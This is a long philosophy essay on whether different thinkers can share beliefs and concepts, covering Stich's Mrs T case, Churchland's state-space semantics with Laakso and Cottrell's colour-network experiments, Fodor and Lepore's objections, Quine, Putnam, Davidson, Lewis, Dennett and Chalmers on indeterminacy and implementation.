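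Step 3 is holism about content. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) give the example that, if holism is true, what someone means when she thinks "that's a dog" depends on what she means when she thinks "that's a lightbulb". They also report that Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, in a 1992 book, found holism intolerable because they thought it would make communication, language learning, psychological explanation and scientific progress impossible.

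Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. There is no principled number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but that doesn't make everyone bald. A defender of functional roles could similarly say that some inferences matter more than others, with no sharp line between them. She would still have to explain what makes an inference matter more, and no answer is generally accepted.

Step 4 also depends on what counts as making an inference. Suppose Otto believes that all men are mortal but has never heard of Socrates. He hasn't inferred that Socrates was mortal, but he would if he came to believe that Socrates was a man. Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, points out that a theory can count potential inferences like this one as well as actual ones. Two people could then differ in most of their beliefs and still have one belief with the same causal potential.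 Counting potential inferences seems a good way for functional-role semantics to avoid holism, but Stich thought that it gave the wrong result in some cases.

### A belief with nothing around it

Mrs T worked for Stich's family when he was a child. As a young woman she had followed politics closely, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her. In her seventies she began to forget recent things, such as where she had left her knitting. Later she forgot what a president does and who George Washington was.

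A few weeks before she died, someone asked her what had happened to McKinley, and she answered that he had been assassinated. But she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead. She didn't know what an assassination was, whether an assassinated person dies, or what dying is, and she couldn't say whether she had died herself. When the questioner asked about McKinley again, she gave the same answer.

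Stich simplifies the case by supposing that the illness erased memories but left her reasoning intact. He imagines beliefs as sentences on a tiny screen in the head. Almost all of Mrs T's screen has gone blank, but "McKinley was assassinated" is still there. If somebody put the other sentences back, this one would combine with them just as it used to, so its causal potential hasn't changed. A theory that identifies beliefs by their causal potential therefore implies that she still has the belief, but almost everyone Stich asked said she didn't.

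A more familiar case of the same kind is Stich's eight-year-old son, who could say that E = mc². The boy's state might have the same causal potential as a physicist's, since it would lead to the same conclusions if he knew the rest of the physics. But Stich was strongly inclined to think that the boy's belief was radically different from the one he might express with the same sentence after years of studying science.

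These cases count against identifying beliefs by their causal potential alone, but they don't establish holism. When Mrs T forgot where her knitting was, nobody would have said that she had stopped believing that McKinley was assassinated. To believe that, she needed some beliefs about death but probably none about knitting.

A defender of causal potential can also question whether her reasoning was intact. Stich treats the fact that assassinated people die as one more sentence on the screen, which the illness could erase without affecting how she reasons. But inferring "dead" from "assassinated" might be part of her ability to reason with the word. If so, she had lost that ability, and the causal potential of her remaining sentence had changed. Whether her case is a counterexample depends on where we draw the line between what a person knows and how she reasons, which is very close to the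 line that, according to step 2, we can't draw.

### Similar to the speaker

In *A Content Theory of Belief*, the next chapter of the same book, Stich concludes that Mrs T's belief that McKinley was assassinated gradually became less like ours, and that there was no particular day on which she stopped holding it. He had once looked for necessary and sufficient conditions for two beliefs to have the same content, but came to think that there weren't any, because what we call sameness of content is really similarity.

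On Stich's account, someone who says "Mrs T believes that McKinley was assassinated" is roughly saying that Mrs T is in a state similar to the one that would normally lead the speaker herself to say "McKinley was assassinated". He distinguishes three ways in which two beliefs can be similar:

- They can have similar potential causes and effects.
- They can belong to similar networks of other beliefs, which Stich calls ideological similarity.
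- The words that express them can refer to the same things.

Context determines how much each of these counts. Suppose two television producers are choosing quiz questions and want a child called Alice to win a small prize but not the big one. One suggests asking her what E equals in Einstein's equation, and the other objects that Alice knows that E = mc². That seems a good thing to say. But if they needed somebody to solve a physics problem, they would say that Alice didn't really know it. Stich compares this to asking whether the USSR was more like Canada or Cuba, where the answer depends on whether we mean climate or politics.

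Stich later wrote in *Reply to Egan* that, on this account, content ascriptions are vague, sensitive to context and relative to an observer. Hewson tested Stich's claims about the everyday concept of belief and found that people's judgements favour a narrow account over the broad one Stich attributed to them.

If Stich is right, there is no single answer to whether two thinkers share a belief. Similarity also isn't transitive. The cook's state and the robot's could each be similar enough to a chemist's for the chemist to say that both believe water boils at 100 °C, but too different from each other for the cook to say this about the robot. Stich could accept this, because he was describing how people talk about beliefs and thought it an open question whether beliefs exist at all. This is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to explain what the cook and the robot have in common regardless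 of who is describing them. That explanation requires a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on the speaker.

### Concepts as places in a space

Paul Churchland, a philosopher who bases his account of the mind on neuroscience, proposed a theory of content that seemed to allow such a measure. He developed it for artificial neural networks, in which layers of simple units pass signals along, and the layers between the input and the output are called "hidden". If a hidden layer has three units, each input produces three levels of activity, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space.

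Training adjusts the network's connections so that it responds correctly to more inputs. Inputs that need the same response often end up close together in the space. *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis* (Calvo Garzón, 1999) describes one of Churchland's examples, a network that distinguishes the sonar echoes of mines from those of rocks. Its space has one region for mines and another for rocks, and each region has a spot where the most typical echoes fall.

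In Churchland's state-space semantics, a concept is a position or region in such a space, and two concepts are similar in content if they are close together. Laakso and Cottrell think this explains why different people largely agree about which things are similar, why people recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one, and why they treat some members of a category as better examples than others.

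Fodor and Lepore asked when two people have the same space. Saying that your concept of a dog is in the same place as mine means nothing unless our spaces have the same dimensions. The dimensions are supposed to stand for properties, so we need to know when a dimension in your space stands for the same property as a dimension in mine. Fodor and Lepore said that this was "surely just the old semantic identity problem back again". The same difficulty arises with neural networks. One might have three hidden units and another five, and even if both had three, the second unit in one might respond to quite different things from the second unit in the other.

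In 1998 Churchland answered that a point's content depends on its position relative to the other meaningful points in the space and on its causal relations to stable features of the environment, not on its position along the axes. Similarly, two maps can show the same towns in the same arrangement even if one is printed upside down and at a different scale.

### Sorting 627 colours

Laakso and Cottrell turned this idea into a measurement. They showed the same stimuli to two networks and recorded the point that each stimulus produced in each network's hidden layer. Then they measured the distance between every pair of points within each network. If X*ᵢ* and Y*ᵢ* are the points that stimulus *i* produces in the two networks, the similarity of the networks is the correlation, over all pairs *i* and *j*, between the distances |X*ᵢ* − X*ⱼ*| and |Y*ᵢ* − Y*ⱼ*|.

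Rotating, reflecting or shifting a whole space doesn't change any of these distances, and enlarging it doesn't change the correlation. The networks can also have different numbers of hidden units, because the method doesn't compare one network's axes with the other's. The result is a representational similarity measure, a measure of how similarly two systems arrange the same inputs.

Calvo Garzón reproduces an example from a later paper by Laakso and Cottrell. A network with one hidden unit represents three things, A, B and C, at the points 0, 50 and 100. A network with two hidden units represents them at (0, 0), (30, 30) and (80, 0).

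| Pair | Distance in the one-unit network | Distance in the two-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 42 |
| A and C | 100 | 80 |
| B and C | 50 | 58 |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.91, so the arrangements are very similar, although one is a line and the other a triangle.

The experiments used 627 colour samples, each with readings of its light at different wavelengths. The networks had to sort the samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. In the first experiment, Laakso and Cottrell presented the samples in four ways, which they likened to the sensory systems of different species.

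| Encoding | What the network received |
|---|---|
| Real | 12 light readings, each scaled to a number between 0 and 1 |
| Binary | The same 12 readings, written as 96 zeros and ones |
| Gaussian | The same 12 readings, each spread over five input units |
| Sequential | The sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627, as three digits |

The sequential encoding contains no light readings, but it contains some information about colour because the list was ordered by colour. The first 115 samples were red, the next 120 were yellow, and so on.

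Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each encoding, all with three hidden units but with different random starting weights. Any two networks with the same encoding had a correlation above 0.87. The correlations between networks with the real, binary and gaussian encodings were all above 0.8. Correlations between these networks and those with the sequential encoding were somewhat lower.

The second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. It used a real encoding with all 61 original light readings and a modified sequential encoding. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among those with three to ten, the average correlation between networks with the same encoding was 0.934 for both encodings, but the correlation between networks with different encodings was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought this was most likely because they had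 trained the networks for less time than in the first experiment.

There is strong evidence that the number of hidden units makes little difference. These networks also didn't just reproduce the arrangement of their inputs, since the average correlation between the hidden layer and the input was only 0.232 for the real encoding and 0.333 for the sequential one.

The evidence about different senses is much weaker. To the experimenters' surprise, three of the four encodings were already correlated before any training. The real and gaussian inputs had a correlation of nearly 1, and the binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. Training must have brought the binary networks closer to the others, because the correlations between their hidden layers ended up above 0.8. But these three encodings carried much the same information about light in different forms. Only the sequential encoding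 was really different, and agreement was lower there in both experiments. Laakso and Cottrell concluded that individuals with different senses may represent the world in similar ways. Their results support this for senses that deliver much the same information, but less so for senses that differ as much as the real and sequential encodings.

One could defend the measure by saying that it should classify the sequential networks as different. They received only numbers from a list, so an externalist might deny that their states were about colours. If so, two networks can give samples the same labels without having similar contents, which makes it harder to infer shared concepts from shared answers.

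### Who pairs the points?

Laakso and Cottrell labelled each point with the sample that produced it, so they knew which points to compare across the two networks. The correlation can't supply these labels. In the one-unit network above, A and C are at opposite ends of a line with B in the middle. Swapping the labels of A and C would not change any of the distances in the table, so the correlation would still be 0.91, even though the comparison would now match the first network's state for C with the second network's state for A.

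Churchland's definition of a shared conceptual organisation requires that one space can be rotated, shifted or reflected to fit the other, with matching items identified by the sensory inputs that activate them. Matching items this way is reasonable for colour samples, since an experimenter can show the same sample to both networks. It also makes the comparison partly externalist, because something outside the networks determines which of their states correspond.

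Beliefs are harder to pair. Someone can think about the boiling point of water when there is no steam around, and seeing steam can make her think about other things. We could give the cook and the robot the sentence "water boils at 100 °C at sea level" and compare how each responds to it with how each responds to other sentences. But this gives us the right pairs only if they understand the sentences the same way, which is what we wanted to find out. Researchers now compare much larger networks by similar methods, and they also have to decide which inputs to pair.

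### Rocks and Nebraska

Churchland took the experiments to be a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore, but they replied in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999) that he had confused two kinds of space. In a semantic space, each dimension stands for a property. A space for faces might have one dimension for the width of the nose and another for the distance between the eyes. In a neural space, each dimension is the activity of a neuron or unit. Laakso and Cottrell had compared neural spaces, and Fodor and Lepore saw no reason to assume that states in similar positions in two neural spaces have similar contents.

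They thought Churchland was addressing a different question, how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, and that his answer to it didn't work either. They compared this to asking how valves and transistors can both be amplifiers. So even a successful answer would explain only how different hardware could realize one kind of state, not what content the state has.

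They gave two examples to show that a concept can change when a space gains new dimensions. Suppose one person thinks of things only as hard or soft, black or white, and heavy or light. Her concept of a rock is a position on these three dimensions. Another person puts rocks in the same position on all three, but he also has a dimension for how animate things are, and he thinks that rocks are much more animate than turtles. He may have another dimension for how abstract things are, and think that rocks are about as abstract as numbers. Her space fits inside his, but it would be odd to conclude that they have similar concepts of a rock.

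The example about Nebraska involves a more ordinary difference. Suppose you believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept of Nebraska then has a position on a dimension that I lack. Fodor and Lepore say that the geometry doesn't determine how many differences like this two people can have and still have similar concepts.

The rock example is a good objection to the view that two concepts are similar if they match on the dimensions two people share. Churchland sometimes wrote as if that were enough. The example is less effective against measuring similarity by correlating all the distances between concepts in one person's space with those in another's. If someone puts rocks near animals and numbers, the distances from rocks to many other things change, so his distances correlate less with everyone else's. Similarity can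 therefore be measured even when the dimensions differ, contrary to what Fodor and Lepore say.

This reply assumes that distances between neural states reflect what the person believes about rocks, and Fodor and Lepore would want proof of that. The measure also compares whole spaces. Two networks could have a correlation of 0.93 and still disagree badly about one concept, because a few bad matches make little difference among thousands of distances. We could look only at the distances from the point for rocks, but we would still have to decide which other points to include and whether they should all count equally, which is much the same problem as deciding which inferences matter.

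### The dog breeder and the beginner

People differ in their experience as well as in their wiring. Much of what anyone knows about dogs comes from the particular dogs they have met, and not all of it should be part of what they mean by "dog". Fodor and Lepore called this difficulty the collateral information problem. Calvo Garzón (2003), in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, argues that Churchland can't use Laakso and Cottrell's experiments to solve it.

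Calvo Garzón had given an earlier version of the argument in his 1999 thesis. He noted that Laakso and Cottrell always gave their networks the same colour samples, though sometimes in different encodings. A fair test would use networks with different histories. His example is a network that learns to add two numbers, each a multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 0.5. It can learn to add all 36 possible pairs from five well-chosen examples that cover the whole range. A network given fourteen examples, twelve of which have sums between 0.2 and 0.4, would need more examples to learn the same rule.

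Calvo Garzón compares the first network to a dog breeder and the second to someone who has met few dogs but can still tell them from other animals. He expected the hidden layers of two such networks to correlate weakly, even if the networks gave the same answers. If so, the breeder and the beginner would have different concepts according to the measure, although we would normally say they share the concept of a dog.

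The low correlation was a prediction, and the thesis gives no measurements to support it. Two networks that add correctly might well end up with similar arrangements after different training. But he is right that the colour experiments don't test this, and Cottrell told him they were never meant to.

### What only identity can do

Fodor and Lepore doubt that similarity of content would be much use even if we had a good measure of it. They say that theories of meaning need sameness of content for several purposes, and give examples in which similarity fails.

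The first concerns truth. "Nixon is dead" should be true if and only if Nixon is dead. If Nixon had been in a coma on his deathbed, the sentence would have been false, even though that state is quite similar to being dead. A theory that connected "is dead" with a range of similar properties would get this wrong.

Composition is another problem. We understand "brown dog" and "brown cat" because "brown" contributes the same meaning to both. Whatever is part of a word's meaning should also be part of the meaning of the phrases that contain it. Fodor and Lepore argue that similarity doesn't carry over in this way. In their example, "cat" is similar in meaning to part of a sentence about a leopard on a mat, because cats and leopards are both felines. That sentence also has something in common with one about a destructive explosion, because leopards and explosions are both dangerous. But nothing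 in the sentence about the explosion is similar in meaning to "cat". They think translation has the same problem, since a translator needs rules for building new sentences out of parts.

Similarity of content also seems too weak to explain action. If someone wants something and believes she can get it only by doing a certain thing, she will normally try to do it. This explains her action only if what she wants is the same as what she believes she can get. Zircons are similar to diamonds, but someone who wants diamonds won't normally go to any trouble to get zircons. As Fodor and Lepore say, things can be similar in one respect and not in another, and the respect may matter a great deal.

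Some of these examples are less damaging than they look. The explosion example depends on switching from being feline to being dangerous, so a theorist could avoid it by fixing in advance the respects in which things are compared. If she also measured similarity as distance, she could limit the error. If "cat" is one unit from "leopard" and "leopard" is one unit from a third item, "cat" is at most two units from the third. But Stich's examples suggest that we choose different respects in different conversations.

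The example about diamonds requires sameness only within one person. Monroe's desire and her belief have to be about the same stones, but her concept of a diamond need not be exactly the same as anyone else's. A theorist could therefore use identity of content to explain one person's reasoning and similarity of content to compare different people. Composition could also require identity only within one person, since each person puts together her own thoughts.

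The argument about truth is harder to answer in this way. If the pupil's belief about boiling is only similar to her teacher's, the teacher's belief could be true and hers false, so she could no longer rely on having learned something true. They could also seem to disagree when both were right.

### The best answer open to Churchland

Churchland would probably do best to rely more on the second part of his account, the causal relations between states and the environment. The breeder and the beginner both have states that dogs normally cause, so both can think about dogs, and what each thinks is true or false depending on what dogs are like. The arrangement of their other concepts determines how they think of dogs, and their ways of thinking can be more or less similar. A low correlation would then be evidence that the beginner has a different conception of dogs, but it wouldn't show that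 she lacks the concept.

This also answers much of the argument about truth. Fodor and Lepore say they know of nobody who replaces sameness of meaning with similarity and wants to do the same for the set of things a word is true of. If "dead" is true of exactly the same people for everyone, then "Nixon is dead" can be true in the same circumstances for everyone, however much their conceptions of death differ. Churchland seems to have had something like this in mind when he doubted whether two people's spaces must always match for them to share a concept. Calvo Garzón reports that Churchland's favourite example was light, which Newton thought of as a stream of particles and Huygens as a train of waves.

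Fodor and Lepore reasonably ask, however, why a state's position in a space has to be part of its content if the state can be about dogs because of its causal relation to dogs. Churchland could answer that the position explains what a person will infer about dogs and which other animals she will mistake for them. But then the causal relation would explain most of how people share concepts, and the geometry would mainly explain how they differ. He would also have to solve the existing problems with causal theories, such as explaining why a state is about dogs even though horses seen at dusk sometimes cause it.

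Combining the two parts also helps with Mrs T. Her use of the name "McKinley" still traced back to the president she had read about in 1901, so she was presumably still talking about him. But she had lost almost everything else her remark needed to express a belief about how he died.

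## Whether the facts single out one interpretation

Anyone who says that Mrs T was still talking about McKinley assumes there was a fact about whom her word referred to. Quine argued that there are no such facts. In 1960 he imagined a linguist among people whose language she doesn't know at all. A rabbit runs past, one of the people says "Gavagai", and she writes down "Rabbit" as a tentative translation.

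To test it, she says "Gavagai?" in various situations and notes whether the speaker assents. She first has to find out which of his words means "yes". Quine suggested that she repeat his remarks back to him, because he will probably agree with most of them. After enough trials, she can be confident that he assents to "Gavagai?" in just the situations where she would assent to "Rabbit?".

She learns from these trials when the one-word sentence is correct, but not what the word is true of. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are some undetached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. "Gavagai" might be true of any of these. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of one.

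She could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask, "Is this gavagai the same as that one?" If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" apparently can't be true of rabbit parts, since an ear and a foot are different parts. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine replied that this assumes she has translated "is the same as" correctly. If the speaker's phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", he should say yes even if "gavagai" is true of rabbit parts. Gareth Evans and Fodor tried to improve on this test, but Mark Richard and Christopher Hookway argued that a sufficiently odd translation can accommodate any improvement.

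Quine expected the linguist to choose "rabbit" anyway. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes the maxim he thought she would follow, which is that a short expression probably refers to an enduring and fairly uniform object that moves as a whole against its background. Quine thought the maxim was sensible for writing a dictionary, but that nothing objective made it correct. He meant that there is nothing for the linguist to find out. As Nimtz (2005) explains, the claim isn't about vagueness or the limits of what she can discover. Quine later said that "indeterminacy of reference" would have been a better name than "inscrutability of reference".

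Quine thought that the indeterminacy applied to one's own language too. A speaker who replies "I know that by 'rabbit' I mean rabbits" does little to refute him, since someone could reinterpret both occurrences of the word in the same way. His view of the evidence is more open to objection. He held that the only facts relevant to meaning are facts about how people are disposed to speak in observable circumstances. Someone who also counts the speaker's inner workings, or the history of the word, has more facts for choosing between translations.

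### When whole sentences are at stake

Calvo Garzón stresses that the rabbit example concerns only words. On every translation, the sentence "Gavagai" is correct when a rabbit is present. Quine's separate argument about whole sentences starts from the claim that two theories of the world can agree about every possible observation and still differ elsewhere. Suppose the linguist accepts theory A, and B is a strange alternative that fits all the same observations. Once she has matched the speaker's observation sentences with her own, she can interpret the rest of what he says as stating A or as stating B. One of his sentences about neutrinos might be true on the first translation and false on the second.

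Noam Chomsky objected that in every science the evidence fits more than one theory, yet nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables. Quine replied that choosing a theory of nature settles the facts about tables, but that translation would remain open even if we knew the whole truth about nature.

This reply also depends on Quine's view of which facts matter. The whole truth about nature includes facts about the speaker's brain and his past dealings with neutrino detectors, and Quine needs a reason to think that none of it favours A over B. He also gave no worked example of two such translations, so this argument is less convincing than the one about rabbits.

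### Everyone moves one place

Putnam generalized the problem about words so that it applies to languages we already understand. Suppose a language has names for three people, Ann, Bo and Cy, and "tall" is true of Ann and Bo. We can reinterpret the language so that "Ann" refers to Bo, "Bo" to Cy, and "Cy" to Ann. To keep the same sentences true, we let "tall" apply to Bo and Cy.

| Sentence | Usual interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
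|---|---|---|
| "Ann is tall" | Ann is one of Ann and Bo: **true** | Bo is one of Bo and Cy: **true** |
| "Bo is tall" | Bo is one of Ann and Bo: **true** | Cy is one of Bo and Cy: **true** |
| "Cy is tall" | Cy is not one of Ann and Bo: **false** | Ann is not one of Bo and Cy: **false** |

None of these sentences changes its truth value, so sentences built from them with "not", "and" and "or" don't either. "Exactly two people are tall" also keeps its truth value, because the shift matches people one to one. Relations must be shifted in the same way. If Ann taught Cy, the shifted "taught" applies to Bo and Ann in that order, and "Ann taught Cy" is still true.

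This version seems to go wrong in other possible circumstances. If Ann had been short, "Ann is tall" should have been false, but on the shifted interpretation it would still have been true, because Bo would still have been one of Bo and Cy. We can fix this by letting the shifted "tall" apply to whoever comes right after a tall person in the cycle from Ann to Bo to Cy and back to Ann. As things are, that means Bo and Cy. If Ann had been short, Bo would not have come after a tall person, and the sentence would have been false. So the shifted interpretation now makes "Ann is tall" true in the same circumstances as the usual one.

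Williams's *Davidson on reference* (2012) gives a general recipe for such reinterpretations, under which "Aristotle" could refer to a small furry creature on Alpha Centauri. In Davidson's example, "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" is true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. In Putnam's example, as PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* summarises it, "cat" might be true of cherries. Putnam thought it absurd that reference could be this indeterminate, and he tried to refute metaphysical realism by showing that it led to this result. Metaphysical realism is the view that the world consists of objects that exist independently of our minds and to which our words are linked.

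Williams mentions that the two interpretations differ in some possible circumstances, which might offer a way to choose between them. If Bo had never existed, Ann could still have been tall, but on the shifted interpretation "Ann" would have had nothing to refer to. But someone could avoid this difference by shifting the names to numbers instead of people, since numbers presumably exist in every possible circumstance.

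Davidson assumed that if one account of what makes a speaker's sentences true fits all the evidence, any account produced by such a shift will fit it equally well. Jackman replies in *Radical Interpretation and the Permutation Principle* that this is far from obvious, because an account of truth is only part of a larger theory of the speaker's behaviour. Williams adds in *Permutations and Foster Problems* that the principle Davidson needs would revive an older objection to his theory of meaning, which is that a theory can state correctly when a sentence is true without giving its meaning. For example, "Ann is tall" is true exactly when Ann is tall and everything is identical to itself, but the sentence doesn't mean that.

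An interpreter could require her theory to yield "'Ann is tall' is true if and only if Ann is tall" in exactly those words. The shifted theory would fail this stricter standard, because it directly yields a statement about Bo coming after someone tall. But the interpreter has to get her standard from what people do, and they accept the sentence when Ann is tall, which is also when Bo comes after someone tall. She still needs a reason to describe this regularity in terms of Ann rather than Bo.

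### Relative to a translation

Suppose the cook and the robot both say "Ann is tall". If we give the cook's words the usual interpretation and the robot's words the shifted one, the cook is talking about Ann and the robot about Bo, although they accept the same sentences in the same circumstances. If both interpretations fit all the facts about the robot, the cook and the robot mean the same person by "Ann" only relative to a scheme for translating one's words into the other's. Calvo Garzón argues that measuring the similarity of two neural networks doesn't remove this problem, because it allows more than one translation between them.

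How much Putnam's argument matters here depends on how finely we distinguish contents. If a content is a set of possible worlds, the cook and the robot still share a belief, because what they say is true in the same worlds on either interpretation (except worlds in which somebody is missing). If a content is a structure of concepts, they may not share a belief, since one structure contains a concept of Ann and the other a concept of Bo. So the argument gives us much more reason to doubt that two minds share concepts than that they share beliefs.

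Davidson also accepted a different indeterminacy, which could affect beliefs. Suppose that a woman calls emeralds "blue". An interpreter can take her to mean green and be speaking truly, or to mean blue and be wrong about emeralds. Davidson thought that nothing in the world could decide between these interpretations. In most real cases, more evidence would help. If the woman also calls grass "blue" and picks out green paint when asked for blue, she probably means green. But Davidson claimed that some such choices remain open even when all the evidence is in.

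### Celsius and Fahrenheit

Davidson thought indeterminacy was harmless and compared it to the choice between temperature scales. Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius or 212 degrees Fahrenheit, and the different numbers don't imply that there is no fact about how hot it is. Similarly, an interpreter can choose either scheme for a speaker's words but has to use it consistently.

The analogy works quite well for comparisons between thinkers. Two equally hot pans have the same reading on any scale, as long as we use the same scale for both. Similarly, if we shift the cook's words and the robot's words in the same way, both mean Bo by "Ann", so they still mean the same person. Their words stop sharing a reference only if we use different schemes for the two.

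Comparing one pan's Celsius number with the other's Fahrenheit number would be a mistake, because whether heat flows between the pans when they touch doesn't depend on the scale we use. Davidson needs a similar reason for applying a single scheme to the cook and the robot. Their successful communication isn't enough, because the mixed interpretation makes the same sentences true and so predicts the same success. A single scheme is simpler, but that gives Davidson the reason he needs only if simplicity is more than a convenience for the interpreter.

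Davidson tried to remove the conflict between rival schemes by saying that they describe different languages, and that someone who says "Ann is tall" can be described as speaking either. "Ann" would then refer to Ann in one language and to Bo in the other. Williams raises another difficulty here, since the speaker's behaviour and surroundings are the same in both descriptions, and it is hard to see what gives the word its reference in either language. Williams suggests that Davidson might do better to drop the idea that an interpretation must be true to be useful. Two bedtime stories that contradict each other can be equally good at getting a child to sleep. This would solve Davidson's problem, but an interpretation that is merely useful can't explain what the cook and the robot have in common.

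### Better and worse candidates

Being tall seems a much better candidate for the meaning of "tall" than coming next after a tall person. Lewis at first explained this by simplicity, and conceded that facts about reference would then be no more objective than our standards of simplicity. Williams points out that these standards may depend on vocabulary. If we had the word "shtall" for people who come next after a tall person, and called Bo "Shann", we could state the shifted interpretation briefly: "Ann" refers to Shann, and "tall" is true of the shtall.

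In the 1980s Lewis proposed that some properties are more natural than others, whatever words we have for them. Pieces of gold are all of a kind, and so, more or less, are green things. Things that are "grue", meaning green up to a certain time and blue after it, are not. Other things being equal, the best interpretation assigns more natural properties to a speaker's words. According to Williams, this amounts to measuring simplicity in a privileged language whose basic words stand for fundamental properties. A definition of "tall" in that language would be long, but a definition of "shtall" would be longer, because it would include the definition of "tall" plus an arbitrary ordering of people.

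If Lewis is right, we have the reason Davidson lacked to interpret the cook and the robot in the same way, because naturalness doesn't vary from one thinker to another or depend on what a thinker is made of. But this requires a substantial metaphysical commitment, since Lewis took it to be a primitive fact that some properties are perfectly natural.

Naturalness is less helpful with "gavagai". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis's later theory favours rabbits over undetached rabbit parts. But in 1975 he wrote that we could give the language a good grammar based on either rabbits or their temporal stages, "and that's that". His earlier view seems right about stages, because a biologist who described rabbits' lives as sequences of stages wouldn't get anything wrong.

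### Reinterpreting "cause"

A causal theorist has a more direct objection to the shifted interpretation, which is that Bo plays no part in how people came to use the name "Ann". Ann's parents gave her the name, and people look at her before they say "Ann is tall".

Putnam replies that "cause" is just another word, according to Pears's review of *Reason, Truth and History* in the London Review of Books. Suppose we add "Ann causes people to say 'Ann'" to our theory. On the shifted interpretation, "Ann" refers to Bo, and "causes people to say 'Ann'" is true of whoever comes next after the person who really causes them to say it. Ann really causes them to say it, and Bo comes next after Ann, so the new sentence is true on this interpretation too. Adding it therefore doesn't exclude the shifted interpretation, and neither would adding any other sentence.

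Putnam is right about the sentence, but the causal theorist claims that causation connects Ann with her name whether or not anyone has a word for causation. Lewis defended naturalness in a similar way, replying that a correct interpretation has to satisfy the constraint itself, not just make our statement of it true. This seems a good answer, but Putnam can still ask why this causal relation, out of all the relations between words and things, should count as reference. The answer would have to come from what the relation explains, such as how people who have never met Ann can learn her height from what others say.

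Causes can rule out cherries and creatures on Alpha Centauri as what a word refers to, but they don't rule out rabbit stages. When a rabbit causes someone to say "gavagai", its present stage and its visible parts play much the same causal role as the rabbit itself. Davidson also doubted that anyone could find a suitable causal relation for every kind of word. Even the belief that water boils at 100 °C involves a number, and numbers don't cause anything.

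### A tie for first place

Dennett thinks that two interpretations of an agent can be equally good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that "there can always be a tie for first". In such cases, he thinks the agent's behaviour contains both patterns, and no further fact makes one interpretation the true account of what the agent believes.

Ties between interpretations would make it hard to compare thinkers. If two interpretations fit the pupil equally well and two fit her teacher equally well, there are four ways to pair the interpretations, and pupil and teacher might share a belief under two of the pairings but not the other two. Dennett would have to say there is no fact about whether they share it. That might be tolerable if it happened occasionally, but not if it happened with every belief.

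The shifted interpretation isn't a good example of such a tie. Someone using it to predict whom the cook will ask to reach the top shelf would have to take the cook to be thinking of Bo, then undo the shift to get back to Ann. This looks like a roundabout description of the same pattern, not a second one. A real rival would attribute different beliefs and desires to the cook and predict everything she does equally well. As Dennett argued about the thermostat, such rivals become harder to find as a system's behaviour becomes richer.

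### A rock that runs every program

Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects rather than by how someone interprets it, but they still have to say which physical states play which roles. Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* that the physical facts allow almost any answer, because every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton without inputs. Such an automaton is a list of states with a rule for which state follows which, and a system is open if its surroundings can affect it.

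Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains the argument using a rock. Suppose the automaton simply alternates between two states, A and B, and we watch the rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because changing radiation from its surroundings always reaches it. We can therefore give each minute's range of physical states its own label and match the labels to the automaton:

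| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| State of the automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

Let *a* be the state of being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and let *b* be the state of being in s₂, s₄ or s₆. During these seven minutes, the rock alternates between *a* and *b*, just as the automaton alternates between A and B. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs. If believing that water boils at 100 °C were just a matter of being in a certain state of such an automaton, the rock would believe it too.

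Like the shift of names, this works because we choose the matching afterwards to get the result we want. One might object that *a* is only a list joined by "or", which Fodor would not have counted as a kind. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would support it, though Lewis would presumably have disagreed.

Chalmers objects instead that the rock only happens to go from *a* to *b*. For the rock to implement the automaton, it must be true that if it were in *a*, it would go into *b*, however it had reached *a*. If a passing lorry had shaken the rock at 12:03, it might have gone into some state that isn't on the list. An automaton can also have states that don't come up on a particular run. For example, it might have a rule for going from C to D even though it never reaches C on that run. Putnam's method doesn't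 match these states to anything in the rock, and it reproduces only one run of the automaton.

Chalmers shows that Putnam can meet this objection with two small additions: a clock, which reliably goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the dial's unused settings supply physical states to match with C and D. Anything with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs, and most physical objects probably contain both. Chalmers concludes that such automata have too little structure to describe a mind. A thinker has to be able to respond differently if something different happens, rather than only go through a fixed sequence of states as a wind-up toy does.

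Adding inputs and outputs helps less than one might expect. Putnam argued that any system with the right outputs for its inputs would implement every automaton with the same behaviour, which would make functionalism no different from behaviourism. Chalmers replies that the system must also be one that would have responded correctly to inputs it never received. But he finds that a system with the right behaviour can meet this condition if it has a dial and keeps a complete record of its inputs. Suppose one automaton always outputs 0, and another works out whether each input number is prime and then outputs 0 anyway. A machine built to implement the first would also implement the second if it had a dial and such a record.

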